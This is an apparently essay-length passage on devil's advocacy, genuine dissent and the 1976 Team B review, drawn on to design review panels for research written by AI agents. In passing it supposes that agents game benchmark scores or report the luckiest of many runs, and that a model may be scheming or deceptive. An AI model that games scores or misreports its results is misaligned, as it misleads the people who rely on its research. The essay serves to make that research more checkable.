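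Drafting a formal proposal took most of the year. The drafters interviewed officials who managed analysis, or had done so, because the plan would depend on their cooperation. They studied whether the idea was workable but did not test whether challenged estimates were more accurate. Most of the managers opposed the plan. Many said that criticism belonged at the working level, early in the writing of a paper. Some pointed to tight deadlines. Others said that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is an act. One official asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies had no grounds for believing.

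The drafters listed options ranging from a single temporary challenger to a new office. They noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have much effect. A developer that lets its research managers choose how outsiders will challenge their work should expect them to favor methods that are unlikely to have much effect.

Two senior officials took quite different views of the proposal. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the challenger's different perspective mattered more than expertise. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read every scrap of current reporting. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for the major estimates, replied in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume they always are. But he agreed that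 papers with almost unanimous support, or whose errors could be disastrous, needed special care.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a memo proposing a compromise. Carver's office would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate when a paper was unusually significant, contained clearly controversial judgements, or would do serious harm if it was wrong. The advocate would stay with the paper throughout its preparation, make a case and gather other people's dissents. When a mistake could be very damaging, the advocate and the paper's lead officer would report in writing to the director or to the board of agency heads. These conditions would suit a release decision for a powerful AI model fairly well. But there is no record that Colby acted on the memo, and the agencies never created the system.

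The idea survived in weaker forms. In 1977 the CIA set up a panel of three senior outsiders to criticise important papers, and in 1982 the panel recommended trying devil's advocacy on one or two subjects, despite what it called a mixed record. Over the same decades the agencies developed the written techniques, which analysts could use among themselves without a confrontation. The CIA created a permanent unit for unconventional analysis only after the attacks of September 2001. After the agencies were also wrong about Iraq's weapons, Congress required them in 2004 to carry out alternative analysis, and a 2007 directive made it one of the standards for finished intelligence. Officials responded to failures by demanding more challenge, but they rarely tested whether a given kind of challenge worked.

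### Whether assigned criticism beats none

In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments in which business researchers compared ways of advising a decision-maker. In what Schwenk called the expert approach, people received only a recommendation. With devil's advocacy, they also received a critique. With dialectical inquiry, they received a second plan built on contrary assumptions. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, but the case for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

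This supports adding criticism where there was none. It is much weaker evidence for replacing an ordinary referee with a devil's advocate, because a referee already criticises. Schwenk's control condition is closer to a company accepting its AI agent's paper without criticism.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan used a harder comparison in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Small groups worked on a business case. In the devil's advocacy condition, half of each group wrote recommendations and the assumptions behind them, and the other half criticised them until both halves could accept the result. In the consensus condition, everyone discussed the case without assigned opposition. Devil's advocacy and a third condition, dialectical inquiry, both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better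 than devil's advocacy at bringing out good assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together.

In 1989, Schweiger, Sandberg and Paula Rechner repeated the comparison, this time with managers as participants. Assigned conflict again made people examine their assumptions more critically, and groups performed better as they gained experience with their method. This effect of experience is some reason to keep the same advocate for several reviews instead of appointing a new one each time.

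*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a similar trade-off in a setting closer to a review panel. In a hidden-profile task, each team member holds different information, and the team can find the best answer only by sharing that information and weighing it properly. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they had more personal friction, which could make members less willing to carry out the decision.

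AI agents won't refuse to work with a reviewer who was hard on them, so automated alignment research might avoid part of this problem. But the people who run the agents may still resent the advocate, and they decide whether to fix what the advocate finds.

How much of the benefit carries over to checking research is also uncertain. In a business case, people can reach a better plan by weighing the information they are given better, but a research error may be a wrong inference that nobody in the group knows how to recognise. None of these experiments planted errors in a body of research and counted how many an advocate found. Assigning an advocate probably raises d, the chance of finding a visible error, because the advocate works harder, but leaves b, the share of errors in the blind spot, about the same.

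If that is right, a devil's advocate helps most when there are few reviewers. Suppose that b = 0.2 and that the role raises d from 0.5 to 0.7. A lone reviewer would then miss 44 per cent of errors instead of 60. Four reviewers who all argued the opposing case would miss 21 per cent instead of 25, because most of the errors such a group misses are in the blind spot. The increase in d is a made-up figure, and an advocate who pursues only one line of attack might find fewer errors than a referee who checks each part of the paper.

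Experiments comparing assigned devil's advocates with genuine dissenters suggest that people often discount objections they know are role-played, and may even become more confident in their original view.

### Why assessments of the techniques disagree

The written procedures have weaker evidence behind them than devil's advocacy, although agencies use them more. Artner, Girven and Bruce, of the research organisation RAND, found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) that no agency they asked routinely measured whether the techniques improved its analysis. Supporters mostly relied on what two of them, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, called "face validity", meaning that there is reason to expect a procedure to work if it targets a known mistake in human thinking and appears to prevent it.

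Artner and colleagues did a pilot review of 63 intelligence publications and found signs of a structured technique in 18. Those 18 covered a wider range of outcomes and generally separated assumptions from judgements better than the others. The others tended to assume that present trends would continue.

That favourable result is only weak evidence about the procedures described here. Ten of the 18 publications used alternative scenarios, which are descriptions of several possible futures. Only one was built on an assumptions check, and none openly used devil's advocacy or competing hypotheses, though some analysts may have used these without mentioning it. The reviewers judged the publications against the government's standards for analytic writing, which include considering alternatives, and a paper made of alternative scenarios would almost certainly do well on that standard. The reviewers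 did not check whether any judgement later proved correct, and they describe the pilot as an illustration of how to do a larger study.

Judging the same technique by accuracy can lead to the opposite conclusion. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which thinking through scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. Both sides may be right, because a technique can widen the range of possibilities people consider while making their probability estimates worse. A safety team might reasonably use scenarios to list ways a model could fail, but Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of using them to estimate the probability that the model is scheming.

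The few experiments on competing hypotheses have had mixed results. In a 2000 experiment, Robert Folker gave analysts at military intelligence centres two problems. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy on one and had little effect on the other. In 2004, Brant Cheikes and colleagues at the Mitre Corporation found that the technique reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes) only in people with no professional background in intelligence. Participants worked alone, so the experiment could not show any benefit from analysts challenging each other's entries in the matrix, which is the best way to use the technique according to the handbook.

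A committee of the National Research Council examined the agencies' methods in 2011. According to the National Academies chapter, former intelligence officers devised most of the techniques to overcome or limit biases such as looking for supporting evidence. The committee advised the agencies to evaluate their methods scientifically rather than assume that a plausible method works.

Stephen Coulthart's *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques* (2017) looked for existing research on the techniques, much of it from outside intelligence. This approach favours devil's advocacy, which business schools had been testing for decades, over analysis of competing hypotheses, which a CIA veteran designed for analysts and few other people use. The same imbalance may partly explain why a 2023 review found support for devil's advocacy and none for competing hypotheses. The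 support comes largely from experiments like Schweiger's on group decisions, while studies of competing hypotheses have tested whether people avoid a particular bias or reach the right answer. Researchers have rarely applied these harder tests to devil's advocacy.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock go further in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), arguing that the techniques could do harm and that nobody has measured whether they do. One of their objections is to breaking a problem into parts, as the matrix of competing hypotheses does. The designers assumed that many small judgements would be more reliable than one large one, but each small judgement adds its own error. With five hypotheses and 20 pieces of evidence, a team has to fill in 100 cells, and two careful teams may fill them in quite differently. Nobody had tested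 whether the procedure reduces this random variation or increases it.

Their other objection is that biases come in opposing pairs. A procedure that makes overconfident people less confident may leave them, or people who were already well calibrated, underconfident. Without measuring both errors, an agency can't know when it has gone too far. Likewise, a devil's advocate in alignment research whose job is to attack every safety result will attack the sound ones too, and a developer that believed all the objections might discard a method that works.

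An organiser can test whether the devil's advocate role improves a reviewer's judgement by giving the advocate some papers with planted errors and some that specialists have already checked closely, without revealing which is which. A second reviewer with the same training would read the same papers under ordinary instructions. If the advocate finds more of the planted errors than the second reviewer but raises just as many extra false objections to the sound papers, the role has made the advocate more suspicious but no better at telling good work from bad.

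## Finding people who really disagree

A genuine dissenter may raise the same objections as an assigned devil's advocate, but believes them. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have tested whether this matters to the people who hear the objections, and mostly found that it did. But the experiments usually measured how those people thought or what they chose to read, and only occasionally whether they reached the right answer.

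### The same words from a dissenter and an advocate

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, kept the arguments constant and changed only the critic's apparent motive. She describes a first experiment, begun in 1998, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands. The lowest was "$1 to $75,000" and the highest was more than $525,000. The researchers had picked a case on which people favour a low award, and all the participants started below $150,000.

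Each participant had three supposed colleagues, whose messages the researchers had written. Two of them always agreed with the participant. The third agreed in some sessions and argued for a high award in others. Some participants believed that this person meant it, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a genuine dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case file or of other people's messages, and they considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth concludes that this second group were convincing themselves they had been right.

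Perhaps they discounted the advocate because they didn't know what the advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three versions of the role. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from a script. In one version, nobody knew the advocate's own opinion. In another, everyone knew that the advocate agreed with the majority. In the third, everyone knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. A fourth set of groups received the same scripted objections from someone who held that position and had not been asked to play a role.

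Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the genuine dissenter came up with more solutions, and did better on a measure that combined number and quality. The three versions of the advocate made no difference to either. Even the advocate who sincerely held the assigned view did no better than the others, although this person differed from the genuine dissenter only in having been asked by the experimenter to play the role. An organiser who finds a researcher with real objections to a paper may therefore lose much of the benefit by introducing them to the panel as its devil's advocate, so it is safer to call them a reviewer.

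In both experiments, however, the "genuine" dissenter also followed a script. Nemeth was testing the effect of believing that a critic is sincere. The design left out anything a sincere critic might do differently, such as preparing more carefully or refusing to drop a point after a weak answer.

### Groups that disagree from the start

Other researchers used people who really disagreed. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups, all three people had preferred the same option before they met. In others, one person had preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and others didn't.

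The outcome measured was the kind of information the group looked for. In the procedure that Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) describe in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, a group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. It then sees one-sentence summaries of further material, such as experts' evaluations, each clearly for or against its choice, and asks for the items it wants to read. A group with a confirmation bias asks mainly for items that support its decision.

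In *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) review their own experiments and report that devil's advocacy reduced this bias, but less than real disagreement did. That is a milder verdict than Nemeth's, whose advocate seemed to make people more one-sided. The results may differ because people can defend their opinion in private and still accept, as a group, that they should read something from the other side.

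The results on persistence, the tendency to stay with a losing course of action or put more into it, are harder to fit into a simple ranking. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups agreed at the outset and others disagreed, and some groups of each kind had one member play devil's advocate. The tendency to persist fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate. Perhaps the advocate kept an argument going that the majority would otherwise have ended. *Group-level integrative complexity* (Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, 2021) lists this experiment among the benefits of true dissent as opposed to role-play, but the result is better evidence for using the two together.

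None of these outcomes measures whether a group got the answer right. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment with students, which Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) report in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. This was another hidden-profile task, so each member saw only part of this information, and that part made the best candidate look worse than the rest.

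The researchers asked for each person's preference in private and then composed the groups accordingly.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

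So a dissenter helped even when wrong, and much more when right. At these rates, about 35 per cent of groups would find the best candidate if a dissenter had one chance in four of being right. Groups succeeded about as often when one person disagreed with two (44 per cent) as when all three disagreed with each other (43 per cent).

The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is the less certain of the two findings. It rests on a difference between 2 groups and 12, and is only just statistically significant. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus looked for the same benefit and found none. In their experiment, 12 per cent of the groups set up to disagree found the best answer, against 24 per cent of those set up to agree. They tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, which did not reliably work, whereas Schulz-Hardt's team first asked people what they thought. The benefit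 of a dissenter who is right is larger, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. But few participants preferred the best candidate, so the researchers could not assign people to those groups entirely at random.

### Why real disagreement might work

Nemeth's explanation is that people have less reason to work out a reply to a critic they know is acting, because they can't change that critic's mind. A critic who believes the objection and keeps repeating it under pressure makes others consider that they may be wrong.

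The critic's effort probably matters too. Sunstein and Hastie point out in *Creating contrarian teams* that devil's advocates gain little by pressing hard, because they have done what was asked of them even if the group refutes every argument they make. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a paper on software that argues with designers, cites research in which advocates struggled to argue for things they did not believe and resorted to superficial points. Nemeth's script protected the advocate from this weakness, but a real review would not.

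Disagreement also makes a group less sure of itself. In the 2002 experiment with managers, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identified confidence as an important link between dissent and the search for information. Kerschreiter and colleagues studied confidence more closely in groups whose members all agreed. They told some groups to expect to justify their decision in an essay, and others to expect a debate, where reading opposing articles would help them rebut objections. Among 41 groups of school and college students, those expecting an essay chose on average about 1.5 more supporting articles than opposing ones, while those expecting a debate chose roughly equal numbers. But 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants, deciding whether Germany should have a professional army, preferred supporting articles whichever task they expected.

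The researchers suspected that the sergeants were more certain, and a third experiment supported this. Moderately confident groups adjusted their reading to the task, but highly confident groups did not. If the same is true of research teams, warning a team that it will have to answer objections should make it look for problems only if the warning comes before it has made up its mind. The warning should therefore come before the agents' results.

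The remaining explanation is that disagreement brings out more information. In the pilot-selection experiment, groups with some disagreement mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes on average. Groups that agreed mentioned 54 per cent and talked for 15 minutes. Members of one such group compared preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. Having a member who was right did not make a group talk longer or mention more facts, so that person probably helped just by keeping the best candidate under discussion.

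This limits how much dissent can help with a shared blind spot. In the experiment, the group's members already knew every fact they needed between them, and disagreement only had to bring those facts out. A genuine dissenter can reduce a shared blind spot only if they disagree because they know something the others do not.

### How far this applies to research errors

None of these researchers asked people to find mistakes in technical work. They counted thoughts, solutions and requests for articles, or recorded how people divided money and which candidate they hired. Producing more solutions to a management problem may be a sign of open-minded thinking, but reviewers of an alignment paper need to find errors such as a bug in its scoring program.

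The pilot-selection experiment, which comes closest, also could not show how often a mistaken dissenter talks a group out of a correct answer. In every group with partial information, the majority began with a wrong answer or had no shared answer. Reviewers of AI-produced research will often be looking at sound work, so this risk could be important for them.

The experiments with sincere dissenters support the general claim that real disagreement works better than role-play, but they do not test Nemeth's finding that asking a sincere critic to play devil's advocate cancels the benefit. That finding should carry less weight until other laboratories have repeated it with larger samples.

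Assigned criticism did better in the earlier experiments that Schwenk reviewed, but those compared it only with a recommendation that nobody had criticised. Nemeth compared assigned advocates with a person who really disagreed, and the advocates did worse. Frey and Schulz-Hardt's results suggest that both findings can be true, with an assigned advocate working better than no dissent but worse than real dissent.

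The advocates in the earlier experiments could also contribute something of their own. In the hidden-profile study where teams with an advocate made better decisions, each member had different clues to a murder mystery. The advocate's job was to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). If a question brings out a clue that clears a suspect, the clue is just as useful whether or not the questioner was acting. Nemeth's script removed this advantage by fixing what the critic could contribute.

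Sincerity should therefore matter least for errors that people can check. If an advocate objects that a score came from the luckiest of 30 runs, someone can check the logs, whatever the advocate believes. But if an advocate argues that honest answers on a test do not imply honesty in use, colleagues have to judge the argument themselves, and they may well take it less seriously from someone who was told to make it. An organiser with only one or two genuine dissenters should probably ask them to look for wrong inferences and problems in the way many results are combined, and leave the code and scores to people assigned to attack them.

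*Uncovering hidden profiles* recommends devil's advocacy only for teams that are already used to criticising each other's ideas constructively. It suggests that the benefit may shrink when each member's evidence is more misleading.

### Finding disagreement before the panel meets

People sometimes hide their disagreement. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research in which some real jurors voted with the majority although they privately preferred a different verdict. It also describes the classic conformity experiments, in which people sometimes went along with a majority that was plainly wrong, but did so much less often when even one other person dissented.

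An organiser can get around this by collecting written judgements before the reviewers learn what anyone else thinks. Each person could state how likely the main claim is to be true, which step they trust least, and what result would change their mind. Suppose twelve researchers read a claim that a training method will make the next large model less deceptive. Nine consider it 70 to 90 per cent likely, one says 50 per cent, and two say less than 20. The organiser asks those two for their reasons. One has misread a graph, but the other has seen a similar method fail as tasks grew longer and should be on the panel. Two of the nine could join that person, since in the pilot-selection experiment one dissenter in a group of three did as much good as a three-way split.

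Asking for reasons is essential, because some people with extreme opinions are careless and others dislike everything. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire that measures a person's general tendency to dissent, developed through four studies with 1,481 people in total. It might help an organiser find people who are willing to speak up, but someone who tends to dissent will not necessarily disagree with the paper under review, or be right if they do.

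Another method is to invite people who have already objected. The Catholic Church abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. According to Nemeth, the Church listened and decided that the objection was irrelevant. A developer could invite a researcher who has published a criticism of the benchmark its agents used. This person will bring real conviction and perhaps years of evidence. But they may also raise the same objection to every paper, and their colleagues may have stopped listening to it.

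Choosing people who differ in other ways is not a reliable substitute for choosing people who disagree. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (1999), in *Selective Information Search and Group Heterogeneity*, found that groups whose members initially preferred different options were less confident and searched for information more evenly. Mixing personalities or genders had no such effect. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that the members of a president's cabinet may be a varied group, but the president chose them for loyalty and a shared ideology. A panel of alignment researchers from five countries may likewise all think that the agents' favourite method works.

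Dissenters may want anonymity, since open disagreement can make colleagues dislike them and a junior researcher may depend on those colleagues for a job. But an anonymous comment gives readers little reason to believe that anyone strongly holds the view it expresses. A fixed pseudonym may be a reasonable compromise. "Reviewer B" could defend an objection over several rounds, while the organiser, who knows who B is, confirms that B chose to raise it. Nemeth's participants could communicate only by computer, so the effect of real dissent does not seem to require a face-to-face argument. In a small field, though, people may recognise B from the argument.

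A review panel may make better use of its disagreements if members join the discussion one at a time. Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups of four students a political question with no correct answer and scored their joint statements on how well they recognised different viewpoints and related them to each other. In one condition, two members began, and the group summed up its discussion before each of the other two joined. Among groups that disagreed, those that followed this procedure scored higher than those that talked freely. There were only 12 groups in each condition, and the groups that followed the procedure did no better than the best of four people working alone. But nobody knows in advance which of four reviewers will be the best, so the procedure may still be worth the extra time.

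### When nobody has an opinion yet

All of this assumes that somebody disagrees. Human research often has critics, because rivals have spent years on the same problem and have tried the method themselves. AI agents may produce a method in an afternoon, and nobody can form a considered view of it by the next morning.

People may, however, already disagree about the assumptions behind the method. A new training technique can, for example, rest on the old assumption that a small model responds to training as a large one does. An organiser could keep a list of such assumptions and the researchers who doubt them, and consult it whenever the agents produce a result that relies on one. This would work best for catching wrong inferences and for reviewing collections of papers that share a theory. It would do little to catch new ways of gaming a score, because no one would have raised concerns about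 them yet.

An assigned critic may also become a sincere one. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing a case against each purchase they have decided to make, then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. Some evidence suggests that writing such a case changes the writer's opinion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how several laboratories repeated a classic experiment. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral one, regardless of whether they chose the topic or the experimenters assigned it.

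But a critic who comes to believe an objection just by writing it down has learned nothing new about the research. One remedy is to have every reviewer write a case against the paper, wait a few days, delete the objections they no longer believe, and present the rest as their own. Since everyone does this, nobody is the official devil's advocate, which might avoid the discounting that Nemeth found. No one appears to have tested this.

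Newcomers can also develop real disagreements quickly. The students in the pilot-selection experiment had 25 minutes to study the candidates before they gave a preference, and their disagreements were enough to improve the groups' decisions. In a preliminary test with 83 people, the three weaker candidates got 25, 33 and 31 per cent of the choices, and the best one got 11 per cent. But those descriptions did not favour a single answer, whereas an AI agent's paper is written to support one conclusion, and may be persuasive. An organiser could hold the paper back and give reviewers the research question, the code, the logs and the raw results. If the reviewers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's, any disagreement would be real, even if they had formed their views only an hour earlier.

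Each reviewer should get all of this evidence. Giving reviewers different parts might produce more disagreement, but the group would then have to combine them. In the pilot-selection experiment, all 19 groups with the full information chose the best candidate, compared with 40 of the 116 groups whose members each had only part of it.

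## Commissioning a rival team: the Team B exercise of 1976

A rival team studies the raw evidence and writes a competing assessment. Reviewers do part of this job when they study the evidence and reach their own conclusions before reading an agent's paper. In the best-known case, in 1976, outside experts got access to the US government's secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and wrote their own assessment. The official analysts became Team A and the outsiders Team B.

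### A complaint about complacency

Every year the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the president, on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Their forecasts had sometimes been far too high and sometimes far too low. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compares them with later counts. In 1957 the agencies expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. The agencies based their low forecasts of the 1960s on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

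By the mid-1970s the agencies had raised their forecasts, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller and the inventor Edwin Land, still thought they understated the Soviet threat. Its chairman, a retired admiral, complained to President Gerald Ford in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)* (1975). According to the latest estimate, Soviet leaders were extremely unlikely to think within the next ten years that they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Anderson called this "seriously misleading" because the evidence was thin on how accurate Soviet missiles were and whether Soviet forces could find American submarines or stop American bombers. He wrote that the analysts had estimated accuracy by simply averaging the best and worst cases, although the data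 could support either. He wanted competing analyses of the most critical questions.

The board met Ford the same day, and the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records doubts about the idea. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger sympathised with the complaint but warned that if the president asked for two views, they would become "stylized". He thought 85 per cent of issues needed nothing elaborate. Ford doubted that the agencies could produce a truly competing judgement, though Kissinger was not convinced that anyone outside them knew enough to do so.

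William Colby had wanted an automatic challenge to the agencies' consensus two years earlier, but he opposed this one. In his reply to Ford, part of *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* (1975), he wrote that he could hardly imagine a temporary group producing a more thorough assessment than the agencies did. Such a group could describe alarming things the Soviets might do, he argued, but intelligence officers also had to say which of them were unlikely. The agency heads endorsed the letter unanimously. They had just spent a day debating seven disputed questions, including missile accuracy, and Colby suggested that the board read the resulting estimate before changing anything.

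The board read it, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Bush agreed.

### The rules and the panels

Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, set out twelve ground rules for the experiment. Leo Cherne had succeeded Anderson, but the draft came from Bush's own side. George Carver, author of the "Devilish Advocacy" memo, sent it to the board to sign, after Bush had written "let her fly!!" on his request for permission. The main steps were these:

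1. Bush would choose three issues in consultation with the president's national security adviser, and a panel of experts for each in consultation with a committee of the board. Nobody working on the official estimate could serve.
2. Each panel would get all the information the official analysts had on its issue. It would work separately from them, to the same deadline.
3. The two sides would exchange drafts only when both had finished, then meet to challenge each other's evidence. They were not to seek a compromise.
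4. Both could revise their drafts, and each would comment in writing on the other's.
5. The agency heads would discuss everything, again without seeking agreement. Bush would issue the official estimate and send the rival reports to selected readers in a separate volume, with both sides' comments.

These rules prevented either side from copying the other's conclusions and stopped a committee from blending two clear positions into a vague one. Two of the panels studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and defence against low-flying bombers. The third studied Soviet strategic objectives, and people usually mean this panel when they say "Team B".

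Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included the veteran official Paul Nitze and General Daniel Graham, who had tried out a devil's advocate for Colby in 1974. Graham had since run the Defense Intelligence Agency, where he formally asked the administration to deal with the estimates' shortcomings. Pulcini's history of the estimates, *Breaking the ONE*, describes several members as well-known critics of arms control talks and of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

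Accounts differ on who picked Team B's experts. The ground rules gave the choice to Bush, but Pulcini writes that Bush asked the board to appoint them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that board members took an active part in the selection. Either way, critics of the estimates helped choose the experts who would reassess them.

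The panel's question was also one-sided. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B described its mandate as finding out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official analysts believed. The team had at most twelve weeks, and it admitted that this was too little time and that its report had flaws as a result.

Team B mainly criticised the analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that Soviet officials did too. Team B also thought the analysts relied too heavily on data from technical sensors and neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and said about strategy. It said they judged each weapons programme separately, dismissed each as not decisive, and so missed their combined effect. This last criticism describes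 an aggregation-level failure. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

### Three meetings and a leak

The two sides met formally three times. According to the Senate committee, the two technical panels had a real exchange with the official analysts and contributed constructively. The discussions of Soviet objectives were less productive. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to face famous and articulate opponents, and neither side changed its position much on the broad issues. Team B had also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, some from the early 1960s, although the agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the new one.

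The official analysts did not share a single view, though the label "Team A" suggested they did. Garthoff records a three-way split in the official estimate of December 1976 over whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. According to the main text, they were striving to come out of such a war better off than the United States. The State Department dissented, denying that Soviet leaders saw victory as a practical goal. The military intelligence services dissented in the other direction. The estimate therefore already included an opinion close to Team B's, as well as the opposite opinion, which no rival panel developed.

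Bush and Cherne had ordered everyone to keep the exercise secret, but details reached the press. In December 1976 the *New York Times* described the challenge as having turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The committee said this was incorrect and that the press coverage in general was garbled and one-sided. It never found out who leaked the details.

The committee considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and some of Team B's technical criticisms valid. But the panel on objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the committee thought this had decided the outcome in advance and made the exercise less useful. It recommended that outside critiques continue, with more representative panels and stricter monitoring.

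One of its members, Gary Hart, went further, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Another, Malcolm Wallop, objected that the committee had refused to ask which side was right. He argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without judging its accuracy. His criticism is fair, and it applies to the committee's praise as well as its blame. The committee found that the technical panels had a good exchange with the analysts, but that does not show that either side's figures became more accurate.

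### What later evidence showed

Garthoff, writing after the Cold War with access to the declassified report, concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The table gives some of his comparisons.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | 500 by 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile missile defences | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
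| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Their possible conversion to intercontinental range was a serious concern | None were converted |
| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to hold it back | Soviet leaders had just cut its rate and did not increase it for nine years |
| The next ten years | Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament |

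He adds that Team B overestimated the accuracy of the two newest Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, which added to unwarranted fears that they could destroy America's missiles on the ground. But he is discussing the report on objectives and leaves out the separate panel on missile accuracy, so his verdict does not show how well that panel did.

Defenders of Team B mostly point to misjudgements in earlier estimates. Wallop recalled that the agencies had said the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that they would not go far beyond it, then that they would not seek decisive superiority. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the choice of members was reasonable because the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading. He would have expected a similar exercise in 1962, after the agencies had exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, to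 consist of people who had doubted the exaggeration. He also noted that by 1978 much of official Washington had come to share Team B's view.

Some of the agencies' staff partly agreed with Team B. An internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, found Team B's report poorly documented and its charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", but judged its central theme "close to the mark". A 2025 introduction to excerpts from Team B's report still credits the team with exposing mirror-imaging and other faults that persist in American intelligence.

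Garthoff's figures support the defenders on the 1960s. He finds it hard to understand why the analysts did not expect the Soviets to want at least as many missiles as the United States had. Moynihan's point about Washington is weaker, since officials can change their minds without being right. Even if mirror-imaging explained the old errors, it did not follow that Soviet leaders were planning to win a nuclear war. They might have wanted equality, which would also explain the buildup.

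Team B's claim about Soviet strategy is harder to settle than the number of bombers. Team B said it was describing what Soviet leaders were striving for, not their chances of success, so the later decline of the Soviet Union does not directly refute it. Wallop cited Soviet military writings in support of Team B's view. One of Team B's central statements was that there was no evidence that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence, which Garthoff calls demonstrably untrue. It seems fairly clear that Team B pushed the estimates in the wrong direction for its time, since in Garthoff's judgement the official estimates of that period and later already tended to overstate the threat.

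A developer could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its safety team wrongly cleared a model two years ago and has been too cautious ever since. If the developer responded to the old failure by appointing a rival team of known pessimists, it would make the excess caution worse.

### Whether the exercise was only politics

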